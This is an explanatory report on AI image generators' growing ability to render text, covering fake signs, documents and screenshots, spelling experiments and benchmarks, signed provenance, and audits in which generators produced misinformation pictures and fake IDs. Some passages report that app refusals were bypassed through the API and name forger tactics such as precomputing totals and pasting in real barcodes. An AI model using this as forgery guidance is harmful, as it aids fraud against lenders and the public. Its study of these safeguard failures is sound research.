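# Fake signs and documents made by image generators, and the remedies of signed provenance and media education

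## Fake visual text and the two remedies proposed for it

An image generator is a program that turns a written description into a picture. The first widely available ones could draw a convincing street, but the letters on its signs came out misspelled or misshapen. In December 2022, Liu, Garrette and colleagues at Google Research traced much of this problem to the part of the generator that processes the description, and built versions that spelled far better. Their paper, *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, includes a short ethics statement.

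They wrote that better rendering could help people make "fake signs and other misleading images containing visual text". Visual text is writing inside a picture, such as the words on a sign, a receipt or a screenshot. Because image generators were becoming widely available, the team expected better education about misinformation and better digital signatures to be important countermeasures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a file. Anyone else can use it to check that the file has not changed since it was signed.

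The warning is three sentences long, and Liu and colleagues did not specify who should teach what to whom or who should sign which pictures. They tested neither remedy. Their example resembled the paper's own spelling test, which consisted of 500 prompts for a sign with a given word written on it.

### What the fakes imitate

Misleading images commonly contained text well before image generators could render it correctly. For *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), 83 trained raters reviewed English-language fact checks published up to November 2023, including 135,838 in the broadest stage. About 80% of the images associated with false claims contained text, and the text was usually relevant to the claim.

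One explanation comes from the visual theorist Sol Worth, whose best-known article is "Pictures Can't Say Ain't". According to Messaris's summary in *What's Visual about "Visual Rhetoric"?*, Worth argues that language has a syntax for making claims about the world, while a picture only shows something. A photograph of a shop needs writing, such as a notice taped to the window, to state that the shop owes $4,000 in tax. Messaris accepts the argument only in part. He points out that picture-makers have long built arguments by setting images side by side, and that leaving a claim unspoken lets them deny it. Writing gives a forger the exact name, date, sum or slogan that the picture lacks, but it also commits the forger to details that somebody can check.

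A *sign in a photographed scene* is persuasive because viewers assume the camera happened to find its words there. Dufour and colleagues give the example of a photographed airliner whose painted name someone had changed from "Singapore Airlines". Similarly, a photograph of a protest shows people in a street, and only their placards show their cause. Signs also tend to be flat and plain, which leaves few traces in the pixels for an examiner to find.

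A photo of a *document* shows hardly any scene. People photograph a sheet of paper only for the diagnosis, balance or order printed on it, and the letterhead and seal lend that content an institution's authority. *SynCred-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this borrowed authority "credible form". It pairs this with "credible circulation", the scan shadows, creases, glare from a photographed screen and other marks that genuine papers pick up as people copy and forward them. Such marks suggest that the document has been handled, and they also give an innocent explanation for blurred letters.

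*Fake screenshots and headlines* attribute statements to people or newspapers that never made them. People often treat posts by public figures, journalists and institutions as authoritative statements, according to *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (2026), so a picture of a post passes for evidence of what its author said. The picture has no link back to the original, as *Categorizing Social Media Screenshots for Identifying Author Misattribution* (2024) points out. Failing to find the original does little to show that the screenshot is fake, because the author may have deleted the post. Dufour and colleagues also found genuine screenshots of news articles that preserved an error after the newspaper had corrected it.

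A *caption or label inside the picture* works differently, since nobody mistakes it for part of the scene. Barthes (1977), in *Rhetoric of the Image*, argued that every image has several possible meanings and that words fix one of them, a function he named "anchorage". His example is an advertisement showing a dish that is hard to identify until the reader learns from the caption that it is rice and tuna with mushrooms. A caption that gives a city and a culprit for a photograph of a fire does the same, and the photograph itself may be genuine. In Dufour and colleagues' data, most cases in which someone misrepresented what an image showed involved pictures that carried their own false context. These pictures also spread easily, because anyone who forwards the picture forwards the claim with it.

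The forms overlap, as in a phone photograph of a screen that shows a news page about a letter. Documents, screenshots and news pages are all text-rich images, whose meaning lies mostly in the writing. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a separate problem because detectors had been shown to work mainly on natural scenes.

### Public misinformation and private fraud

Which remedy can help against a fake depends more on how many people it has to reach than on its form. A fake receipt can work with a single reader, unlike a fake headline, which has to reach many.

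When a picture circulates in public, a viewer may know the street or be able to call the ministry, and one published correction can serve everyone. But corrections take time. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which spread in May 2023 during a brief dip in share prices before official denials took hold.

In private fraud, the picture goes to a claims handler, a loan officer or a parent who receives a photographed hospital bill, and no fact-checker sees it. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) put three people with lending experience in the loan officer's position. The three reviewed packages of bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms without knowing that AI agents had altered every file, and before anyone had asked the issuers for confirmation.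 Of their 132 judgements, 14 contained a concern that traced to the forgery. All 14 were based on inconsistent numbers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement, and no remark about appearance identified a real edit. Three reviewers are a very small sample, and the files were edited PDFs, not pictures from an image generator. Still, the result fits the point about particulars, because where reviewers noticed the forgery, they did so from what the documents stated.

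An office can call a document's issuer or check a ledger, which the public usually cannot do. Wu and colleagues observe that a fabricated payment screenshot causes a loss when accounting staff accept it as proof of payment instead of checking the transaction records. Checking the records works no matter how realistic the screenshot is.

Both remedies therefore work differently for the public than in an office. Media education for the public has to teach habits that a mildly interested person will keep up without access to any records, while office staff can be taught a procedure that their employer enforces. Signatures are also easier to use within a closed group, where a lender could in principle insist on signed statements from a known set of banks. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), accordingly lists fraud prevention among the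 uses of these techniques. Social media readers can't reject every unsigned picture, because so many genuine ones are unsigned. The parent with the hospital bill is in the worst position, with neither a fact-checker nor an office procedure to rely on.

A census built on fact checks, like that of Dufour and colleagues, covers public claims but misses nearly all private fraud, which appears, if at all, in the files of banks, insurers and the police.

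### Forgery before and after generators

People faked documents, signs and social media posts before AI could generate them. According to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, a survey of fake identity documents by Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026), forgers before 2015 printed copies and altered text by hand, and consumer editing software later let them move pieces of one document into another. To fake a sign, people could use joke websites that placed their words on a stock photograph. To fake a post, they could use tools such as TweetGen, whose output, according to *Categorizing Social Media Screenshots for Identifying Author Misattribution*, nobody could distinguish from a screenshot of a real post. Dufour and colleagues found that AI-generated images were rare in fact checks until the spring of 2023, and that simple methods were still in the majority when their data ended in November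 2023.

They also noted that generators of the time seldom produced screenshots or memes. That is no longer true. By June 2026, Yang and colleagues had made 600 fake notices, receipts, chat windows, charts and exam papers with OpenAI's GPT Image 2, the only model they found reliable enough. By October, Wu and colleagues had listed releases that Google, Alibaba and xAI also advertised for their typography or planned text layouts.

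Image generators reduced the skill needed for forgery. A forger with an image editor had to match typeface, perspective, lighting and paper grain, while a generator handles all of these from a one-sentence description. Forgery also takes less time, because the user can ask for a correction in plain words and keep the rest of the picture. On cost, Wu and colleagues point to cheap services built for high volume, and to models that anyone can download and run without a fee per image or an account that a company could suspend. They add that some generators accept reference pictures, so a forger can use the same face or letterhead throughout a series, and the separate fakes then seem to confirm each other.

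It is less clear how far criminals have moved to the new tools. Das and colleagues cite OnlyFake, an underground service that sold what they describe as AI-generated passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 of them. Yet *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) concludes that underground suppliers seem to rely mainly on fixed templates and ordinary image editing, with generative AI in a minor role. Both accounts could be right if sellers use AI for the portrait and a template for the card. The difference matters for signatures because a generator that labels its own output cannot label a card made in an image editor.

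### Provenance is not truth

Provenance is the recorded origin and editing history of a file. The main scheme for signing such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft helped to found. Young and colleagues at Microsoft write that "validated provenance data is not proof that the content is true", so a reader who has checked the signature still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

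Dufour and colleagues' collection includes a photograph of a petrol station's price display, which people shared as evidence of what fuel cost. The display was in a testing mode. If the camera had signed the photograph, the signature would have been valid even though the claim was false.

The opposite also occurs. Wu and colleagues describe a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing that was accurately labelled as AI-generated. The authorities still detained the publisher for a false emergency claim. A generated picture can also be true, such as a café poster that shows the real opening hours. A picture with no label or signature could have come from a camera, from a generator that adds none, or from a generator whose marks were lost before the picture reached the viewer.

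The two remedies depend on each other here. Young and colleagues found general confusion about what provenance tools are for, and called for education to correct it. A reader who thinks a signature means the content is true may be worse off than one who has never heard of signatures.

### Hit rates and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a person or a program separates fakes from genuine items:

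hit rate = fakes called fake ÷ all fakes

false alarm rate = genuine items called fake ÷ all genuine items

Yang and colleagues showed 100 generated pictures and 100 real ones to a group of 20 university students and collected five judgements on each picture. The students correctly identified generated pictures in 301 of 500 judgements (a hit rate of 60.2%) and called real pictures fake in 179 of 500 (a false alarm rate of 35.8%). Here "fake" means only that a generator made the picture. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that treating every such picture as untrustworthy is a simplification.

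A hit rate and a false alarm rate each mean little alone. Someone who calls everything fake has a hit rate of 100% but no discernment, the ability to tell real from fake. Suppose an office receives 10,000 documents, 100 of them forged, and its staff perform like these students. They will catch about 60 forgeries and wrongly accuse about 3,540 honest applicants, so only one accusation in 60 will be correct. In public debate, false alarms cause a further harm called the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gets from dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The loan study by Ren and colleagues contained no unaltered files, so it provides no false alarm rate.

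### What each kind of evidence can establish

Experiments on generators measure how accurately a model draws the words it is given, which shows what the model can do but not how people use it. In an audit, testers ask public services for fakes and count the refusals, so the result holds only for the versions and wordings they tried. A well-documented case proves that a deception took place, but Wu and colleagues caution that case reports cannot show how often such incidents happen overall, or which generator was used unless someone has confirmed it. Tests of people can measure how often they accept fakes and how often they reject genuine images, though participants who know that fakes are present are more alert than a clerk doing routine work. Benchmarks measure the same two error rates for detection software, but only on one collection of pictures from particular generators.

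Readers can work out from the published design what a valid signature implies, provided that the keys are safe and the software follows the rules. Security researchers test those conditions with attacks, which can prove that a weakness exists but do little to show that none does. Field measurements count how many files reach viewers with their provenance records intact and how many platforms display those records. Media education can be tested most directly, with a trial that randomly assigns people to a lesson or to none and compares them afterwards. The trial needs to include genuine items as well as fakes, because a lesson that taught people to doubt everything would also lead them to catch more fakes.

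## Experiments on how image generators learned to spell

The garbled signs of 2022 came mostly from the way generators processed a prompt.

### From prompt to picture

An image generator turns a prompt into a picture in three steps. First, a tokeniser cuts the prompt into tokens, chunks of text from a fixed list, and replaces each token with its number in that list. Common words usually have their own number, while rarer words take several. A text encoder, a language model already trained on large amounts of writing, then converts these numbers into vectors, long lists of numbers that represent what each token means in its context. Finally, an image module draws the picture from the vectors. Many image modules use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, with the vectors guiding each step. Others are autoregressive, which means they produce the picture piece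 by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the earlier pieces.

An image generator loses a word's spelling at the first step, when it converts the prompt into tokens. If its vocabulary contains "coffee" as a single token, the encoder receives one number, which does not indicate that the word has six letters or that two of them are f. *TextPixs* (Gillani, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CLIP, an encoder that many generators used. For the word OPEN, CLIP produces vectors close to ideas such as "accessible" and "entrance", but these contain no explicit record of its letters.

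Liu and colleagues call such encoders character-blind. A character-aware encoder receives the text letter by letter. Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2, Imagen and the other well-known generators of the time were character-blind, though they could pick up some spelling indirectly. Web text may include pronunciation guides, typos and words with dashes between the letters, and some photographs have captions that repeat the words shown in the picture. Learning from photographs is inefficient because the image module has to learn each token's spelling separately, and only from pictures whose captions contain that token.

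### How well the encoders spelled

Liu and colleagues built a text-only test called WikiSpell to measure how much spelling the encoders retained. A model receives a word from Wiktionary and must write it with a space after each letter. The team sorted English words into five groups by how often they occur on the web, from the most common 1% to the rarest half, and tested 1,000 words from each group.

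The team mainly compared T5, the character-blind family of language models that supplied Imagen's encoder, with ByT5, a related family that receives text as bytes, which for ordinary English means one letter at a time. In the main test, they froze the encoder and trained only the part that writes the answer. The score therefore measured how much spelling information the encoder passed on, which is what matters for an attached image module. They also tried training the whole model, and they tested PaLM, a far larger character-blind language model, on the same words.

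| English words spelled correctly | T5-XXL, encoder frozen | T5-XXL, fully trained | ByT5-XXL, encoder frozen | PaLM, 540 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest 1% | 66% | 68% | 98% | 100% |
| Rarest half | 65% | 90% | 98% | 99% |

Surprisingly, T5 spelled common words no better than rare ones, because its tokeniser represents 87% of the most common words as single tokens, which hide their letters completely. Rare words are split into smaller pieces that recur in other words, so further training raised T5's score on them from 65% to 90%. The same training barely changed its score on common words, because practice on other words does not reveal the letters in a single token.

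PaLM's near-perfect score surprised the team, who called it "the spelling miracle". A large enough model can infer the letters inside its tokens from web text alone. But PaLM had 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), too many for a practical image generator, and it spelled only 63% of Thai words correctly, against 99% for ByT5. Because ByT5 has direct access to letters, even its smallest version spelled 97% of the most common English words correctly, with 300 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as PaLM.

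### Spelling inside pictures

Liu and colleagues then trained five image generators. Two used T5 encoders, two used ByT5 and one combined the two, and all five learned from the same captioned pictures for the same number of steps. Their test, DrawText Spelling, consisted of 500 sign prompts, with 100 words from each WikiSpell group. Each generator drew four pictures per prompt, and character-recognition software read the results. A picture counted as correct only if the whole word matched, regardless of capitalization.

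Accuracy rose from 75% to 94% on common words and from 47% to 83% on rare ones. The paper's summary does not name the baseline for these figures, but it is almost certainly Imagen-AR, a version of Google's Imagen that the team had trained further on uncropped pictures. The team reports a lead of at least 15 points over Imagen-AR on the most common words. Its lead over its own T5 generators was at least 25 points, which is too large to match the 19-point rise on common words. Imagen-AR had also trained for more than six times as many steps, so the team's lead over it did not come from longer training.

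The team checked 128 of the software's results by hand and found that it had never marked a wrong word as correct, but had marked some correct words as wrong. Of the larger ByT5 generator's words that were marked wrong, 34% were actually correct, compared with 9% for its T5 counterpart. The true gap between the generators was therefore probably wider than the scores indicate. One weakness of the comparison is that ByT5 had learned from over 100 languages and T5 mainly from English, so the encoders differed in more than their access to letters. Liu and colleagues reply that multilingual training often makes a model worse at English, which would have put ByT5 at a disadvantage.

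The errors support the explanation. Only the T5 generators replaced part of a word with something similar in meaning ("demonstrafied" for "demonstrated"), spelled by sound ("Torondo" for "Toronto") or inserted extra letters. In pictures of 23 irregular verbs, they added a regular ending 11% of the time, writing "fighted" for "fought". These models seem to have worked out spellings partly from meaning and pronunciation. All the generators dropped, repeated, merged or misshaped letters, as in "stoping" and "posssible". The team attributed these layout errors to the image module, which had the right spelling available but didn't place the letters correctly.

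### A six-word sign

Small differences per word add up quickly on a longer sign. Suppose a sign has six common words and the generator draws each one correctly or not independently of the others. The chance that the whole sign is right is then the accuracy per word multiplied by itself six times:

0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18

0.94⁶ ≈ 0.69

At 75% accuracy per word, about one sign in six is usable, and at 94% about two in three. Someone making a fake sign can ask for four versions and keep the best. Under the same assumption, the chance that at least one version is flawless is 54% at the lower accuracy and 99% at the higher.

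Assuming that a character-blind model's errors are independent from one picture to the next overstates how much trying again helps. For at least 10% of the most common words, the T5 generators misspelled the word in all four pictures, which suggests that the encoder lacked the spelling and that asking again would not help. The ByT5 generators never misspelled any of these words in all four pictures. Their mistakes were sporadic, so a patient user can get rid of them by trying again.

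### The hybrid encoder and its limits

Generators that used ByT5 instead of T5 followed general prompts less closely. When raters compared pictures for 200 such prompts, they judged that the T5 generator matched the prompt better in 60% of cases. The ByT5 generators more often left out an object or gave it its usual colour instead of the requested one. Liu and colleagues solved this by combining the outputs of the large T5 encoder and a small ByT5, which made the encoder only 4.8% bigger. The hybrid kept most of the gain in spelling, and raters no longer found a clear difference on general prompts.

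Two problems remained. When prompted for a sign saying "Please refrain from arguing with the chimpanzees", even the character-aware generators dropped, repeated or merged words and letters. The team concluded that fixing this would require changes to the image module. The ByT5 generator also failed at other writing systems. When prompted for a sign with the word "dog" in Greek, Russian or Chinese, it drew a sign but could not write the word, although its encoder could spell in all three languages. About 95% of the training captions were in English, so the image module had been trained on very few examples of other scripts.

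### Glyphs and character recognition

Later designs addressed the image module directly. In glyph conditioning, a program writes the requested words in an ordinary font and gives the generator that picture, or features computed from it, alongside the prompt. (A glyph is the drawn shape of a character.) The generator no longer has to reproduce letter shapes from its training, so its main task is to fit the given shapes to the surface, light and style of the scene. Gillani and colleagues list several early versions. GlyphDraw did this for Chinese characters, AnyText extended it to multiple scripts, and GlyphControl added it to existing generators. TextDiffuser, a related system, set the position of each character before generating the image.

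Ordinary training scores a picture by its overall resemblance to the training pictures, so a P that looks slightly like an R barely affects the score, although it ruins the word. Gillani and colleagues therefore supervised training with a character-recognition program, which reads the generated picture and compares the result with the requested text. The training procedure then adjusts the generator to reduce the difference. Their system also uses glyph conditioning and a penalty for using the same area of the picture for neighbouring letters, intended to prevent the merged letters that Liu and colleagues had seen.

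The combined system had a character error rate of 0.08, compared with 0.21 for the best earlier system tested. The rate is the number of letters one would have to insert, delete or change to fix the text, divided by the length of the correct text. Even so, only 75% of the texts were entirely correct.

### Language models as encoders and as generators

Developers also replaced the older encoders with general-purpose language models. Alibaba's Qwen-Image, released in 2025, uses a language model with 7 billion parameters to process the prompt, compared with 4.6 billion for the T5 encoder in Imagen. It uses another 20 billion parameters to generate the image, according to the sizes listed in *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026).

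Model size alone probably does not explain the improvement. In WikiSpell, an 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM correctly spelled only 84% of the most common words and 62% of the next most common group. Training material is likely to matter as well. *TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares published designs and lists glyph encoding, joint processing of text and images, training on paragraphs and page templates, and broader character coverage.

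Another change removed the division between encoder and image module. In March 2025 OpenAI built its image generator into GPT-4o, a multimodal model, which handles text, images and sound. *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), the company's announcement, presents image generation as a basic ability of its language models. One sample picture shows a whiteboard with notes on modelling text, pixels and sound together in "one big autoregressive transformer", with "next-level text rendering" listed among the advantages. OpenAI chose those words for a demonstration, so they give only a rough idea of the design. The likely benefit is that the image module has access to everything the language model has computed about the prompt, instead of a fixed summary from a separate encoder.

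The HiDream developers make a similar case for their model, which has no separate text encoder and works directly on pixels. Many diffusion models draw a compressed version of the picture and then expand it, which can blur fine strokes. HiDream's model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 97.9% on a test of long English texts, while Qwen-Image, with 27 billion, scored 94.3%. The two models also differ in training data and many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate a cause as well as the T5 and ByT5 experiment did. Outsiders cannot make such a comparison for the leading commercial models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*, OpenAI declined to say whether ChatGPT Images 2.0 uses diffusion, an autoregressive design or a mixture.

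### Planning before drawing

Newer generators can plan a picture's content before they draw it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that reasons about the prompt and can search the web. Developers can set how much the later GPT-Image-2.6 plans. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide says more planning can help with dense text but can also introduce unwanted changes.

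An experiment in *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) indicates that planning can greatly improve an image generator's results. The researchers wrote 801 prompts with AI help, choosing tasks that defeat current generators. One text prompt asks for a printed page with 12 rhyming lines that all end in "-ation". Under strict scoring, a picture passes only if it meets every requirement. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 passed 30.4% of the text tasks, but 62.2% when GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrote the prompts first. On tasks that require a calculation, the pass rate rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. Because the generator was the same, many of its failures must have come from working out what to draw. A weaker rewriting model brought almost no overall improvement, so the quality of the rewriting also mattered.

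The original problem has not entirely gone away. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, current in December 2026, advises users to spell unusual words and brand names letter by letter when needed. Separating the letters makes the tokeniser more likely to give each one its own token, as ByT5 did automatically.

### Current scores

Two benchmarks are widely used. CVTG-2K has 2,000 English prompts, each for a picture with two to five separate pieces of text, and measures the share of words rendered correctly. LongText-Bench tests longer passages in English or Chinese, although the English ones are mostly a few dozen words long. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues built a harder test from 1,600 real posters, slides, signs, documents and screens. Half of its prompts require at least 240 characters, and the longest requires more than 8,000. Its complete-text score deducts points for missing, altered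 and extra text anywhere in the picture.

The table gives scores out of 100. The GPT Image 1 row comes from *HiDream-O1-Image* and the others from Zhaoqianqian and colleagues.

| Generator | CVTG-2K, words correct | LongText-Bench, English | LongText-Bench, Chinese | TextCanvasBench, complete text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] (2024) | 49.7 | 60.7 | 0.5 | 12.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | 65.5 | 44.6 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
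| GPT Image 1 (2025) | 85.7 | 95.6 | 61.9 | not tested |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 82.9 | 94.3 | 94.6 | 39.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro (2025) | 77.9 | 97.6 | 94.9 | 66.1 |
| GLM-Image (2026) | 91.2 | 95.2 | 97.9 | 51.2 |
| GPT Image 2 (2026) | 90.0 | 96.4 | 98.3 | 70.8 |

The rendering of Chinese text went from almost complete failure to near parity with English in about two years. LongText-Bench does not test other languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Arabic, Hindi and Thai. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026) reports that OpenAI advertised better rendering of non-Latin text in general.

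In *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), SenseNova-U1.5 has the highest English scores, with 98.8 on LongText-Bench and 94.8 on CVTG-2K. Differences of a point or two at this level mean little. *HiDream-O1-Image* gives GPT Image 2 a score of 96.1 on the Chinese part of LongText-Bench, more than two points below the figure in the table.

Adding more separate pieces of text used to lower accuracy in every system, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). The open model in *LLaDA-Image* (2026) still shows this drop, from 89.2% of words correct with two pieces to 85.7% with five. GPT Image 1 fell from 87.8% to 82.2%, but GPT Image 2 rose from 89.0% to 90.4%. The layout problem that the generators of 2022 could not handle is now much smaller, at least for a handful of short texts.

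OpenAI's announcements describe progress mainly in words rather than scores. *New ChatGPT Images is here* promised "denser and smaller text" for GPT Image 1.5. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports more than 3 billion images a week across the company's image products but gives no spelling score.

### What still goes wrong

GPT Image 2 scored 70.8 for complete text, well below its scores in the same test for letter shapes (97.7), layout and style (97.0), and preserving facts and meaning (99.0). Most of its errors must therefore leave the essential facts intact, and many may be additions. In *WeGenBench* (2026), GPT Image 2 drew 85% of the characters that the prompts required, but only 52% of the characters in its pictures had been requested. The figures for Google's Nano Banana 2 were 82% and 43%. A forger who specifies the name and sum on a receipt may also get an invented line,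 which could contradict the rest.

Weaker models also change facts in text that they spell perfectly. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues describe a picture in which ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro turned a storage capacity of 2 TB into 2 KB. In another test, they kept four facts in each scene constant and increased the surrounding text from 256 to 1,024 characters. On a menu, Seedream then changed a price of 12 yuan per skewer to 12 yuan per portion. Its accuracy on the fixed facts fell by 12.6 points, and the open model Boogu's fell by 22.9. The accuracy of GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro barely changed, and they kept 189 and 191 of the 192 facts.

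*Tiny print* remains difficult partly because each line has so few pixels. A 60-line page that fills an image 1,536 pixels high has about 26 pixels per line, or about 13 if it takes up only half the height. OpenAI's prompting guide recommends comparing higher quality settings for small or dense text.

*Sums* often come out wrong when the generator has to calculate them itself. Hu and colleagues set tasks such as drawing 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. Nano Banana Pro passed 38.1% of these tasks and GPT Image 2.5 only 6.5%. A receipt poses the same problem if the prompt lists the prices but not the total. A forger can easily avoid such errors by having a language model compute the total and putting it in the prompt. This could deprive loan reviewers of a useful clue, since in the study by Ren and colleagues their only well-founded suspicions came from numbers that did not agree.

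Maps and diagrams need each label in the right place, and an image generator can spell a street name correctly but put it beside the wrong street. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* reports that OpenAI named diagram labels as a limitation, along with angled, hidden or reversed surfaces.

*Barcodes* are probably harder still. The widths of the bars encode digits, and the last digit of a product barcode is a check digit calculated from the others, so a pattern that only looks like a barcode will seldom scan. The nearest category that has been measured is Hu and colleagues' symbolic tasks, such as circuit diagrams, chemical structures and sheet music. Nano Banana Pro passed 25.6% of these and GPT Image 2.5 passed 20.5%. But a forger can make a working barcode with ordinary software and paste it in, and many people who look at a photographed receipt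 will never scan its barcode.

### Spelling and convincingness

*TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that distorted writing once made generated pictures of documents fairly easy to recognise. Better spelling has removed that clue for people and detectors. But the generator that spells best may not make the most convincing fake. GLM-Image and GPT Image 2 score almost the same on LongText-Bench, yet their ratings differed widely when professional annotators judged general pictures on a scale of 1 to 10 for *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026). GPT Image 2 received 9.10 overall and 8.80 for fidelity to the real world, while GLM-Image received 2.40 and 2.35. The prompts were not for forged documents, but a picture of a fake street sign also needs a believable street.

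An image can also score well on spelling while containing errors that would expose it as a fake at once. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues swapped blocks of text within 24 real pictures, so that correct words were attached to the wrong things. The complete-text score changed by 0.2 points, while the score for correct associations fell by 100. An equivalent swap on a bank statement would put one account's balance under another account.

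Low scores on hard benchmarks do not mean that forgery is difficult. Hu and colleagues chose prompts because generators fail at them, and they caution that the scores do not represent performance on easy ones. A false notice on a shop door needs only a few words, and the forger can discard any picture that comes out wrong.

Some fakes can be made without an image generator. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra, a language model that writes code, produce each picture as a web page. It passed 65.4% of the text tasks, against 41.5% for Nano Banana Pro, the best image generator. Its pictures were rated less attractive than those of GPT Image 2.5, at 4.61 out of 10 against 5.51. The lower rating hardly matters for a fake screenshot, because a genuine screenshot is also a picture of text that software has set in an ordinary font.

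## Audits of generators and recorded cases of fake visual text

OpenAI and Google prohibit using their image generators to deceive people. Three audits between December 2025 and June 2026 tested whether such rules prevent deceptive use.

### What the auditors obtained

NewsGuard, a company that keeps a database of false claims circulating online, tested Google's Nano Banana Pro two weeks after its release. As Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) report in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, NewsGuard's analysts chose 30 claims that had spread in October and November 2025 and that a picture could plausibly support. There were five claims each about health, US politics, European politics, the Middle East and major brands, and five from Russian influence operations. The analysts turned each claim into a short prompt, and the generator produced a picture for all 30 at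 the first attempt.

Many of these pictures depended on visual text, such as a fake graph showing that measles protects people against cancer and a fake CNN broadcast announcing that vaccines cause autism. Others, such as a picture of people tampering with a ballot box, needed little or no text. In three cases the generator added believable details that nobody had requested. One prompt mentioned a company's chief executive without naming her, and the generator made the fake more convincing by putting her real name in the handle of an invented social media account.

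Thirty prompts are too few to rule out occasional refusals. A generator that randomly refused one such prompt in 20 would still accept all 30 about a fifth of the time (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). The result does rule out a safeguard that catches most false claims. The judgments of how convincing the pictures were are less reliable, because NewsGuard's own staff made them.

In The Atlantic's *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026), a reporter describes making more than 100 fraudulent images with ChatGPT Images 2.0 shortly after its release. They included prescriptions for opioids, vaccination cards, tax forms, bank alerts, passports, and screenshots of articles that The Atlantic and *The New York Times* had never published. The fake articles had the right layout and typefaces, and the generator filled in the names of real authors.

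Most of the flaws were the kind benchmarks would predict. A pharmacy receipt had the right sum for the items but the wrong state tax. The map on a fake Uber receipt showed a car crossing water where there is no bridge. The reporter assumed that the barcode on a boarding pass would not scan, and thought the handwriting on the prescriptions looked more like a stylus on a tablet than a pen on paper. Screenshots were the most convincing, as expected, since the generator did not have to imitate paper, ink or lighting. The reporter did not say how often the generator refused, so the test shows only how many kinds of document it would forge.

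AI or Not, a company that sells software for detecting AI-made content, ran the third audit, which covered identity papers. According to its *AI Generates Fake IDs*, in June 2026 it made 75 attempts to obtain driving licences, passports and national identity cards from 16 commercial generators. The documents covered 17 countries and the 16 most populous US states. Sixty-nine attempts (92%) produced a document of some kind.

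That 92% measures how often the generators complied more than how good their fakes were, since it includes documents with the wrong fonts, garbled small print or misshapen seals. Only five generators produced documents that AI or Not graded as plausible with no noticeable defects: Google's Nano Banana and Imagen 4 Ultra, ChatGPT Images 2.0, Recraft v4 and Grok. The company did not publish how many of the 69 documents reached that grade. It also did not submit them to the automated checks that a bank might use, such as reading a passport's chip, verifying the check digits in its machine-readable lines or consulting the issuer's database. AI or Not reports that the detector it sells caught every fake, but it gives no result for genuine documents, so the report does not show how often the detector flags those by mistake.

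### Refusals as a safeguard

A generator can refuse a request at several points. The language model that receives the prompt may decline it, or a separate program trained to recognise prohibited requests may block it. Another program may inspect the finished picture and withhold it. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that Images 2.0 has "multiple layers of image-specific safety protection".

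All these layers have only the prompt and the picture as evidence of the user's purpose. A fake restaurant receipt looks the same whether it is meant as a film prop, an exercise for trainee accountants or a false $60 expense claim. Receipts, invoices and screenshots have so many honest uses that a filter strict enough to stop fraud would also block many honest users. Passports should be easier to block, because few people have a good reason to request a realistic one. The 69 identity papers are therefore stronger evidence of weak safeguards than The Atlantic's receipts.

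Companies have also decided to refuse fewer requests. In the opinion article *The Democratization of AI Image Generation*, Kumar (2025) writes that OpenAI strictly prohibited realistic pictures of public figures in 2022, then allowed them in 2025 as part of a move away from "blanket refusals". Chomnalez and Rubinson note that Midjourney, another generator, refused every request for Joe Biden or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Blocking famous names is comparatively simple, but it does not prevent someone from generating a fake hospital bill that names nobody famous.

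AI or Not found that ChatGPT and Recraft v4 refused some requests in their apps but fulfilled the same ones through a programming interface (API), which lets software developers' own products send requests to a model. Most people use a generator through a consumer app, where the company controls the instructions and filters around the model. The company may apply fewer filters to the API and leave some of the checking to the developer, who knows what the product is for. AI or Not reached the models through Fal, a platform that offers many companies' generators, so Fal's settings may explain part of the difference.

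Refusals also depend on a company controlling access to the model. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, nobody else sees the prompts, and the user can remove any filter that came with the model. A company can quickly tighten the rules of its own service, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Kumar points out that open models already ran on home computers in 2025.

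Even so, better refusals by the leading companies would make some forgeries harder for now. All five generators that AI or Not rated highly are proprietary. The open-weight Qwen-Image also did much worse than GPT Image 2 on long, complicated documents. That gap matters for forging a tax form, but much less for a protest placard, which needs only a few words.

### Fakes that circulated in public

Fact-checkers, by contrast, start with posted pictures that somebody has questioned. The French protests of October 2026, some of which ended in looting, led to several such pictures.

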